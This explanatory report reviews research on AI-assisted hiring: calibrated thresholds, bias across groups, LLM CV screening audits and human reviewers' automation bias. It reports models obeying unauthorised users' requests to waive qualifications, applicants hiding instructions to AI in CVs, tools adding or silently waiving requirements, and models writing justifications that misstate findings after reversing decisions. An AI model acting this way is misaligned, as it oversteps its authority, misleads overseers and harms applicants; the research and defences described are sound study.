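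The formula never selected ethics, because under 4% of the reviews discussed it. The formula doesn't account for how much a rare aspect matters when it does come up. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that people will always judge such aspects, and giving a random sample of cases a full review. In hiring, this approach would suit requests for disability adjustments.

### Are the scores really probabilities?

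The thresholds work only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 5% of the applicants who get 0.05 are suitable, about 30% of those who get 0.30, and so on. A mark of 60 out of 100 from a language model does not mean that the applicant has a 60% chance of being suitable. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared the marks that several models gave to CVs with the same models' yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The cut-off that best reproduced those decisions ranged from 53 to 73, depending on the model. If a vendor replaces the model behind a hiring tool, an applicant with a mark of 60 could therefore move from one side of the cut-off to the other, even if the employer's settings stay the same. The paper recommends calibrating the tool on the employer's own jobs, possibly through a small pilot.

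Calibration errors matter most near the thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed setting a separate threshold for each class. By a formula in Lonkar, an employer checking a low threshold would have to read 299 randomly chosen rejected files without finding one suitable person to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those rejected were suitable.

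To be useful, calibrated scores also have to separate suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the tool gives everyone a score of 0.10, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but every file ends up in the review band.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that confidence scores can look good on one of these qualities and do poorly on the other. They had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage of text, and it got 81% right. The model's ratings of its own confidence looked well calibrated. But it used only eight different values, and no threshold on them could pick out a set of answers that was even 90% correct.

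They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. Using the classifier's score, the system could automate 62.1% of the answers at 95% accuracy. Of the answers left for people to check, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall, so reviewers would spend more of their time on answers that needed correcting.

The classifier did much worse on six new sets of questions. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the automated answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen for these questions, the system could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy. An employer that sets its thresholds using applications for sales jobs should therefore not assume that the same thresholds will work for engineering jobs.

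This study used one small model, and larger models may be better judges of their own answers. The classifier also needed thousands of questions with known answers, and an employer has no comparable data because of selective labels.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same thing several times and count how often it gives each answer. Derner found that when the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, the count doesn't show whether it is fairly sure or almost certain, so the thresholds can't separate the two. In two of six set-ups, a system that relied on the count alone never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the count with graded ratings of risk and ambiguity avoided this, though it took eleven model outputs per decision.

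Derner also cites studies in which telling a model how serious its mistakes would be did not reliably make it defer at the right times. Writing "missing a good candidate is a very serious mistake" in a prompt therefore does not set a threshold for when the model should defer.

Language models may also fail to detect when a choice is close. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs of CVs for 186 real job advertisements. In some pairs one candidate had extra relevant qualifications, and in others both had the same qualifications, worded differently. The models should have declined to choose between equal candidates, but they often picked one. They were better at picking the stronger of two unequal candidates, which Claude Sonnet 4 did 96% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger and newer ones made better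 choices, so current models may do better still. An employer could repeat the equal-pairs test with its own tool fairly cheaply, because the test doesn't require data on hiring outcomes.

### When the tool is less certain about some groups

A score can be calibrated for applicants as a whole but wrong for a group among them. Suppose 1,000 applicants each get a score of 0.04, and 40 of them are suitable. But 100 of them belong to a group that was rare in the training data, and 13 of those 100 are suitable, compared with 27 of the other 900. If the software rejects everyone who scores below 0.05, it rejects all 1,000 without a person reading their applications. That is right for the 900, since only 3% of them are suitable, but the smaller group should not have been rejected unread, because 13% of its members are suitable.

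In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse, under UK law, systems that withhold uncertain predictions and leave those cases to a person working without the tool. They are concerned about the people whose cases are handled this way. These people may wait longer, and their result depends more on which official they get, while others receive a faster and more consistent decision. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little or poor data, so a neutral-looking rule sends more of their members to a person.

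The Equality Act 2010 prohibits a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an organisation would have to show that sending uncertain cases to people reduces mistakes, and that no less discriminatory method would do. The alternatives they mention are recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, and showing the reviewer the prediction with a yellow flag that marks it as uncertain. They prefer the flag on legal grounds, because everyone then goes through the same process and the reviewer still sees the prediction. They are less sure that it leads to better decisions, since a reviewer might treat the flag as a reason to reject someone the model had favoured.

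Their two examples, loans and the risk of reoffending, are hypothetical, and the argument applies less well to hiring. Whether review is a disadvantage depends on what would otherwise have happened. For a borrower whom the software would have approved, review means delay and some risk of refusal. In the hiring example, the software accepts 20 people without human review and rejects 600, so for most applicants the alternative to review is rejection, and review gives them a chance of being accepted.

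The greater danger in hiring is that the tool is confidently wrong about some people and scores them far below the band. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found errors of this kind in five datasets of photos, X-rays and texts. Letting the model skip the cases it was least confident about raised its average accuracy in every dataset, but helped the group with the lowest accuracy less. In comparing pairs of sentences, skipping half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On photos sorted by hair colour, skipping cases lowered the worst group's accuracy.

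The models had learned shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, for example, so a model can learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients. A hiring tool could similarly learn to favor CVs without gaps, and score people who took time off to care for a child so low that a slightly wider review band would still miss them.

Jones and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group, but this requires knowing the group of each person in the training data, which employers often don't. Using a separate threshold for each group requires the same information about each applicant, and a threshold that openly depends on sex or ethnicity could be challenged as direct discrimination, for which UK law allows almost no justification.

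An employer that has the data can start by counting how many applicants from each group fall below, inside and above the band. If one group is mostly below the band, a person should read that group's rejected files first. The count cannot show whether the scores are right.

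## How should the AI act within the authority it is given?

After deciding which applications its software handles, an employer also has to decide what the software may do with them. The AI should judge whether applicants meet the employer's requirements, without dropping any or adding its own. If it cannot tell what a requirement means, or if someone wants an exception, it should pass the case to a person with the authority to decide. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that AI models often fail to do this, though some of the failures are easy to reduce.

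### Interpreting a requirement and waiving it

Suppose an office job requires three years' experience of managing staff. One applicant is a former ship's officer who commanded a crew for five years. The CV never mentions "staff management", but the officer clearly meets the requirement, and recognising this is part of evaluating the application. Another applicant has managed a team for only 18 months but looks excellent in every other way. Advancing this person means waiving the requirement, and the authority to do that should belong to a named person, such as the head of HR.

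In the design of *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit of CV screening by language models, a recruiter may ask the model to assess a candidate or explain an assessment, but only certain users, such as an HR administrator, may authorise an exception. Research cited in the audit gives some reason to restrict exceptions, because it found an association between managers overriding hiring tests' recommendations and employees leaving sooner.

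The wording of a requirement sometimes settles whether a decision interprets it or waives it. Counting ten years in the trade as equivalent to a degree is interpretation if the advertisement asks for "a degree or equivalent experience", but a waiver if it asks only for "a degree". A useful test is whether the tool can quote the requirement and then quote something in the CV that satisfies it as written.

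Software can also change a rule by adding to it. A tool adds a requirement if it marks applicants down for a career gap when the employer never asked for continuous employment. An added requirement is harder to notice than a waiver because nobody requested it.

The campaign group Privacy International gives an example in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), from its tests of two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February. On Talenteria, it asked applicants for a technologist job which coding languages they knew, and entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. An applicant who listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the label "No match". The tool's explanation was that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list.

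Privacy International argues that a human recruiter would have recognised a strong programmer. That is probably right, but the tool had no information about whether the employer insisted on all five languages. If the employer did, the applicant failed the requirement, and only a person could waive it. Marking the applicant down for knowing extra languages is much harder to defend. Talenteria (2026) replied that these questions are for strict requirements such as a licence or permission to work. According to Privacy International, the set-up page did not explain this at the time, so an employer could easily have used the question as the testers did.

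### Who can tell the AI to make an exception?

People inside the company may also try to change the rule. A recruiter might want a friend on the shortlist, or a manager might be in a hurry to fill a post. *Can AI Judge You?* tested how four language models responded to such requests, using 56 CVs, half of which lacked three required qualifications.

In the main test, a user without the necessary permission asked the model to waive a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist them. The model complied about 65% of the time when it was given only the hiring rule, and 6% of the time when it was also given explicit rules about what users may change. The rate fell to about 1% when the software also replaced the spaces in the user's text with a special character, so that the model could tell that text apart from the employer's instructions.

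A model that refused everybody would get a perfect result on this test but be useless to an employer that sometimes has good reason to make an exception. The researchers therefore also sent requests from authorised users, and with both protections in place, three of the four models complied with all of them. The models also mostly resisted users who merely claimed in their message to be an administrator, because the software separately identified the user to the model.

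These are large improvements for a few lines of instructions, but the researchers point out that a prompt can only communicate permissions. The application still has to check who the user is and enforce what they may do. An employer could also keep waivers away from the model altogether by having the HR administrator tick a box that other users cannot see, leaving the model only to assess evidence. Ordinary software can reliably check whether a user is on a list, so there is little reason to give that job to a language model that gets it wrong one time in a hundred.

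Applicants sometimes hide instructions to the AI in their CVs, so the AI should treat everything in a CV as evidence and never as an instruction.

Permission controls limit who can make exceptions, but the people allowed to make them can still make bad ones. If the head of HR tells the model to exclude a well-qualified candidate for a bad reason, a model that obeys is following the company's decision about who has authority, and someone else in the company has to catch the problem.

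### Which kind of output follows the qualifications best?

An AI that stays within its authority must also be able to do the job. The audit tested this with 210 CVs for 14 roles in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each role, a language model wrote a CV with all the required qualifications. The researchers then made 14 variants of it by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. They checked a sample of the changes with experts in the relevant fields, who agreed about 80% of the time on which CV was stronger.

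The four models, which anyone can download and run, judged the CVs in six ways. They shortlisted or rejected a CV, graded it from 1 to 5, scored it from 0 to 100, or marked each qualification on a checklist as present, absent or unclear. They also chose between two CVs and ranked sets of four. The table shows the share of the 14 roles in which a model's average judgment became less favourable after the CV lost three required qualifications.

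| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

The 0–100 scores followed the qualifications best, while the yes-or-no decisions often did not change. MiniMax-M3's average score for the backend engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 when the three required qualifications were removed from the CV, but it still shortlisted the CV every time. If the employer considered those qualifications mandatory, the model had in effect waived them without being asked.

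One weakness of a total score is that strengths can make up for a missing requirement. A nurse with no licence but an outstanding record might score 80. A checklist would avoid this if the models filled it in correctly. They reliably noticed added qualifications but were less reliable at noticing missing ones, with detection rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer should probably use a checklist for mandatory requirements and a score for everything else, after testing whether its model notices missing requirements.

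Comparing candidates directly worked less well. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last. An employer that gives such a model applications in batches, in order of arrival, would favour the later applicants in each batch. The employer could detect this by running every comparison in both orders, and could count any pair where the winner changes as a tie.

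The audit used synthetic CVs and did not measure job performance, so it shows whether models respond to stated qualifications but not whether they pick good employees.

### Does the same CV get the same result?

Privacy International tested consistency by submitting identical CVs to ten identical job listings (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members used their real work histories, one for a legal officer job and one for a technologist job. Talenteria's scores for the legal officer CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and its scores for the technologist CV ranged from 1.9 to 3.3.

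In a later round, the testers told Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. Two of the ten identical legal officer candidates scored below 6, while the technologists all scored well below it. Inconsistent scoring therefore matters most for applicants near a cut-off. The platform also did not apply the cut-off properly. It rejected two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it did not reject the two low-scoring legal officers. The testers suspected a technical fault.

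Both platforms also preferred CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement, even though one of them contained a placeholder where the degree should have been. Talenteria replied that its system does not favour AI-written CVs as such, but a CV tailored to the advertisement contains more matching terms. This is a weak defence for an employer trying to find the better candidate.

The tests covered two people's CVs on free trials of two products. Talenteria has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family, changed how it scores, and let recruiters override its scores. Qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently, as Talenteria pointed out, but an employer can ask two recruiters why they disagreed, while the platforms did not explain how they scored a CV.

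Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, ran a larger test on 13 chatbot versions that were free to use in mid-2025. Ten had good or excellent reliability when they scored the same CVs three times. But the reliability measure compares random variation with the differences between CVs. Those differences were large here, so a chatbot could rate well even if its scores for a single applicant varied a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro got one of the best reliability ratings, yet its scores for one underqualified CV had a standard deviation of nearly 30% of their average.

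Consistency is also worth little if a model's scores don't separate qualified candidates from unqualified ones. Webster gave each model CVs written for other jobs. For an HR manager post, GPT-4o scored the HR candidate 83, a call-centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24. Grok 3 scored them 92, 92 and 89. In another test, a service worker's CV used finance terms in absurd contexts, such as overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave it 92 for a finance director post, but gave 15 to a similar CV without the terms. GPT-4o gave both CVs low scores.

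Grok 3 also looked almost free of racial and gender bias on the two better-qualified CVs, because it gave everyone nearly the same score. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality". Such a tool could do well in the kind of bias audit New York City requires, so an employer should first check that it can tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. The employer can do this in an afternoon by sending the tool some CVs for the wrong job.

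These chatbots are well out of date, and current models would very likely do better on such easy tests. But Talenteria was still using GPT-4-generation models in early 2026, so an employer should check which model its vendor uses before assuming that newer results apply.

### When should the AI pass a case on?

The review band described earlier sends people the cases with middling scores. Some cases should go to a person whatever their score, because the difficulty is not how strong the applicant is:

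- **The requirement is unclear.** The tool should ask the person responsible for the requirement, as in the case of the five coding languages. One answer can settle the matter for every applicant, including those the tool has already rejected, whose files it should then assess again.
- **The applicant misses a requirement but there is a case for an exception.** The tool can describe the case, and somebody with the power to waive the requirement should decide.
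- **A user asks for something they may not authorise.** The tool should leave the assessment unchanged and tell the user who can approve the request.
- **Repeated assessments fall on both sides of a cut-off.** The result then depends on luck, and a person should read the file.

The last of these is easy to put into practice. Suppose a tool scores an applicant below the cut-off one time in five, as with the legal officer, and each run is independent. If the employer runs the tool three times and rejects the applicant only when all three scores are too low, the chance of automatic rejection falls from 20% to 0.8%. About half the time all three runs put the applicant through, and in the other 48% they disagree and a person decides. Repeating the run doesn't catch a consistent mistake, since Grok 3 would presumably have favoured the silly CV all three times.

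The tool should not refer every slightly difficult case to a recruiter. If it did, recruiters would soon stop reading the referrals carefully. The CV from the ship's officer, for example, needs some thought but no referral, because the evidence is there and the requirement is clear.

When the tool refers a case, it should specify what information is missing or unclear. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists "expressing uncertainty" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the impact of errors. For example, the note "Registration unclear: the CV lists four years of nursing in Ireland but no UK registration" shows a recruiter what to ask the applicant, while a general warning that the AI may be wrong gives them nothing to check. A confidence percentage helps only if the employer has calibrated it.

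### What reasons should it record?

The reasons an AI gives for a decision may not match the decision or the evidence. *Can AI Judge You?* examined 2,191 cases in which a user or a CV pushed the model to change its original decision. The model changed its decision in 93 cases, and each time a new problem appeared in its justification. When it kept its decision, this happened in only 8 of 2,098 cases.

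The first result is not very surprising, because a model that reverses a decision without new evidence or proper permission has no good reason to give, so something in its justification has to be wrong. The type of error matters more, because some errors are harder to detect than others. In one example, the model switched from rejecting a candidate to shortlisting them and also changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met". The record then looked consistent, and a reviewer could have found the error only by opening the CV. In another, the decision contradicted the explanation next to it, which a simple automatic check could catch.

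The record should therefore include, for each requirement, the finding and the passage in the CV that supports it. It should list any exception separately, with the name of the person who approved it. If the applicant with 18 months' experience gets an interview, the record should read "not met, waived by the head of HR", not "met". Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the tool misread the CV, and the employer cannot compare how people hired by exception perform with how other hires do. The record should also include the versions of the model and the hiring rule, since a change to either can alter the results.

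Privacy International's test of Manatal shows why a score alone is not enough. When the testers added a requirement for proficiency in any one of six languages, including English, a candidate's match score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language skills. The tool may have sensibly inferred English from a CV written in English, or it may have made a mistake. It gave no explanation, so a recruiter could not tell which.

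A reason that looks accurate may not be what produced the decision. The audit examined whether reasons fitted the evidence and the permissions, but not what happened inside the models. A recorded reason is best treated as a claim that a reviewer can check against the CV.

### What do AI developers require?

Employers that build screening tools on commercial models must also follow the developers' terms, which can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. For "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", it requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. The employer must also tell the candidate that it used AI. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy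 update* limited such requirements to consumer-facing uses, but the current policy does not.

Anthropic does not require a person to review some wholly favourable decisions, such as approving insurance cover for treatment a clinician has ordered. Advancing a job candidate is not one of them. Anthropic gives no reason, though a good one would be that advancing one candidate can mean another loses a place. Anthropic also exempts applying a fixed rule "where the model exercises no judgment about the individual", which should cover a simple right-to-work question.

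Taken literally, these terms rule out the two-threshold system for employers that use Claude, because a person has to review every case, including the clear acceptances and rejections. The terms are stricter than UK law on this point.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. This covers both favourable and unfavourable decisions, but the policies do not define review or specify whether it must come before the decision. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is looser, prohibiting automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in areas including employment. An employer could argue that a manager who monitors the whole system is supervising it, even if they never open a rejected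 CV.

The developers will struggle to enforce any of this. Anthropic monitors how people use its models and can suspend an employer's access, but a developer can see only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't tell whether a recruiter read the CV afterwards. If an employer runs a downloadable model on its own computers, as it could with all four models in the November audit, the developer can't see the inputs and outputs either.

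## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

In experiments, people often fail to notice when an AI is wrong, although laws and developers' terms that require human review mostly rely on them to do so. Volunteers who got racially biased advice about job candidates largely copied the bias, and professional recruiters with a fairly accurate tool made more mistakes than the tool would have alone. HR and banking staff in another experiment disagreed with their AI almost half the time, yet it still changed which sex they favoured. The encouraging results come from recruiters who received new information about the candidates, or who looked for people the AI had not suggested.

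### What a catch rate measures

The obvious way to judge reviewers is by their catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that they find and correct. If a tool makes 20 mistakes and the reviewer corrects 12, the catch rate is 60%. Employers can seldom calculate it because of selective labels: they see how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed, so they don't know which decisions were mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a test with known answers.

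A catch rate means little without the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right. A reviewer who ignores the tool and tosses a coin will overturn about half of its decisions, correcting about 10 of the 20 mistakes but also spoiling about 40 of the 80 correct decisions. The catch rate is 50%, but the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to about 50. An employer can easily count overrides, but that count doesn't separate corrections from new mistakes.

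Automation bias tends to lower both figures. A reviewer who approves everything corrects none of the machine's mistakes, but also overturns none of its correct decisions. The opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. This tends to raise both figures. An employer that tells its recruiters to be more sceptical, in order to reduce automation bias, may therefore get more bad overrides as well as more good ones.

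### Copying a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and separate raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The candidates' names and membership of student and cultural societies indicated their race.

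The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. Each participant screened candidates once without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates as strongly as three real language models had, or reversed that preference. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

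The analysis covered 1,526 scenarios after exclusions. Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, they followed the AI almost exactly. For high-status jobs, they favoured White candidates 75% of the time when the AI did so 74% of the time. When the AI favoured White candidates only 26% of the time, participants did so 25% of the time. With severely biased advice, they gave most of the places to the AI's preferred group in 85% to 91% of scenarios, depending on the type of job and the direction of the bias.

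Thinking poorly of the AI gave people little protection from its biases. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias towards non-White candidates for high-status jobs still shifted choices by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices moved by only about 4 points when the AI followed the familiar stereotype of White people in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but by about 49 points when it did the reverse. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination. This would be a problem in hiring, since a tool can pick up biases that nobody has thought to look for.

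Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status seemed to make less stereotyped choices, with shifts of about 13%. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies further testing but not yet buying the training.

The participants came from an online research panel, and probably few were professional recruiters. Those with hiring experience did no better, as far as the researchers could tell. More seriously, the four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI was not a mistake in any single scenario. The experiment shows that human reviewers can fail to correct an AI's bias, but not how often they would approve someone who obviously could not do the job.

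The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, but participants still chose that person in 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios. The researchers removed those scenarios because the choice suggested inattention, although an employer cannot as easily remove decisions made by inattentive reviewers.

### Disagreeing without correcting

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different response from professionals. The experiment, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 people in Germany and Italy. Those who worked in HR chose whom to hire, and those who worked in banking chose whom to lend to.

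The applicants were real people. In the hiring version, they were members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. A professional who "hired" one of them earned more if that person had got more sums right. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, based on their sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

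The warning did not change how often the professionals followed the AI. They agreed with it 55% of the time whether or not it was biased, according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference abstract. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with an AI than without one. However, the AI seems to have learned from the same applicants it was grading, so it probably did better than a hiring tool would with new applicants.

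The AI still influenced who was chosen, despite this disagreement. Professionals without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. An employer could therefore see its recruiters override the AI in 45% of cases and wrongly conclude that they were judging candidates independently.

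Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to pick the kind of applicant they had earlier said they preferred. But these preferences affected choices no more among people with the AI than among people without one.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held small workshops with them. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. Most recruiters likewise don't find out whether they were right to reject someone.

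### Why 55% and 90% are not comparable

The 55% and 90% figures from these two experiments measure different things, so they can't be compared as rates of following the AI. In the experiment with professionals, 55% of choices matched the AI's preferred applicant in a pair. In the experiment with ordinary people, 90% was the estimated chance that the AI's preferred group got most of the places when the bias was severe and the job was high-status.

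Participants in the Washington experiment had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so one group always got two places and the other got one. If the preferred group gets the extra place 90% of the time, it receives on average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 of the three places, or 63%. That is still a large advantage over equally qualified candidates, but much smaller than getting 90% of the places.

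Somebody choosing at random would score about 50% on either measure, so the advice did influence participants more in Washington. They also had less reason to resist it, because their candidates were equally qualified and the AI's recommendation was an easy way to choose between them. The European professionals were comparing applicants who differed in education, age and interview score, and they had just written down which characteristics they preferred.

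Neither figure measures how often reviewers caught the AI's mistakes. The Washington scenarios had no individually wrong answers to catch. The European experiment had right answers, since the researchers knew how many sums each applicant had done, but the 55% combines agreement with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Why reviewers miss a pattern

Bias is hard to see when cases arrive one at a time. In an experiment reported in *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people each chose between two candidates 60 times, in three rounds of 20. They had an AI's advice only in the second round. In 14 of that round's 20 pairs, the candidates were a man and a woman, and the AI recommended the same sex every time.

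Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable. When the researchers later asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI, only eight mentioned a systematic bias. Fifty-one tried to work out its rules but guessed wrongly, for example that it gave extra weight to education or favored the candidate on the left.

About half the participants got an explanation with each recommendation. The explanation was that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if they had scored higher on something such as education. The difference in education was real, but the recommendation depended on sex. A reviewer who checked the explanation against the CV would have found it accurate and still missed the bias. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI.

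The advice also affected the final round, when people no longer saw it. Compared with the first round, people who had seen no explanations chose the sex the AI had favoured more often, and those who had seen explanations chose it less often. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the AI, but they had not predicted this reversal, and the study had only 130 people split into four groups. The result needs repeating before anyone designs a system around it. If it holds, hiding the AI's score on one file would not make a recruiter's judgement of that file fully independent, because advice on earlier files could still affect it.

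### A better AI and less careful recruiters

To see whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need to know which decisions are right. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each read 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The right answers were known because the applications described people from an OECD survey who had taken a maths test.

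The recruiters worked without an AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or practically 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They got feedback on their first 12 decisions, to help them learn when to trust it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table covers the other 32 decisions and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For recruiters with an AI, the accuracy and time figures are the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

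| Recruiters' AI | AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent about a third less time on each application than those with the weaker AI. They were also one percentage point less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer, though still borderline (p of about 0.05), on a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking a better AI, but much weaker evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions.

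Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get the best results from a lower-quality AI. But the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, well above the rate for recruiters using either imperfect AI. Choosing the lower-quality AI makes sense only if a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal reasons or because people have information the AI lacks.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of the share of the AI's mistakes that recruiters caught. In 1,000 decisions, the better AI would get 850 right and 150 wrong. The recruiters departed from it 261 times and got about 744 right, 106 fewer than the AI alone. Since every departure either corrects a mistake or creates one, they must have corrected about 77 and created about 184. They therefore caught just over half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overturned about 22% of its correct decisions.

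By the same calculation, recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes and wrongly overturned 31% of its correct decisions. That catch rate is surprisingly high for recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own, and it depends on approximate figures for the AI's accuracy. The weaker AI may also have made mistakes that were easier to spot. It is safer to conclude only that recruiters caught a larger share of the weaker AI's mistakes than of the stronger AI's.

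Dell'Acqua explains the lower effort with the model behind the experiment, in which checking an application takes work and a recruiter checks only when the risk of a mistake is large enough to justify it. Suppose checking is worthwhile only when the AI has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will then check a case with a 20% chance of error and skip one with a 5% chance. As the AI improves, the recruiter skips more cases, and any mistakes in those cases go through. This can happen even if the recruiter is neither lazy nor gullible. A recruiter with 1,000 files and a deadline has less time for each check, and so more reason to skip.

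In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer, so distrusting the AI never does harm. In the experiment, however, recruiters with the near-perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they overruled it in 15% of cases and were almost always wrong to do so. The more experienced recruiters gained about 11 percentage points from this AI, compared with 17 for the others. They were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, which helped only when the AI was poor.

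### When the AI adds information

In the experiments so far, the AI mostly assessed the same facts that the reviewer could see, so its advice could help only if the AI weighed those facts better than the reviewer did. An AI that interviews candidates can also give a recruiter information that is not in the CV.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two field experiments with real vacancies on the recruitment platform micro1. The platform's AI interviews each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, including a short coding task for technical jobs, and rates the candidate's skills for the recruiter.

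In the first experiment, the researchers took 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job who had completed the AI interview, and randomly assigned each to a recruiter who saw the interview report or to one who saw only the CV and an automated score for it. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, of whom 108 turned up for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which recruiter had picked them. Counting the 32 no-shows as failures, 46% of those shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

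The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The researchers invited 25,536 of them, chosen at random, to an AI interview and sent the rest straight to a recruiter. Each group ended with 35 finalists. Again counting no-shows as failures, the pass rate was 20 percentage points higher in the group with AI interviews, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. When the researchers shuffled the finalists between the groups at random, a gap this large appeared about 15% of the time.

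Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raised the estimates to 29 and 26 points and made both statistically clearer. But each recruiter worked in only one group, so some of the difference may come from who the recruiters were. The AI interview group in the second experiment was also nearly three times as large, which gave its recruiters more good candidates to choose from. The researchers estimate that this could account for up to 4.5 points. Passing an interview also doesn't show that a candidate will do the job well. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

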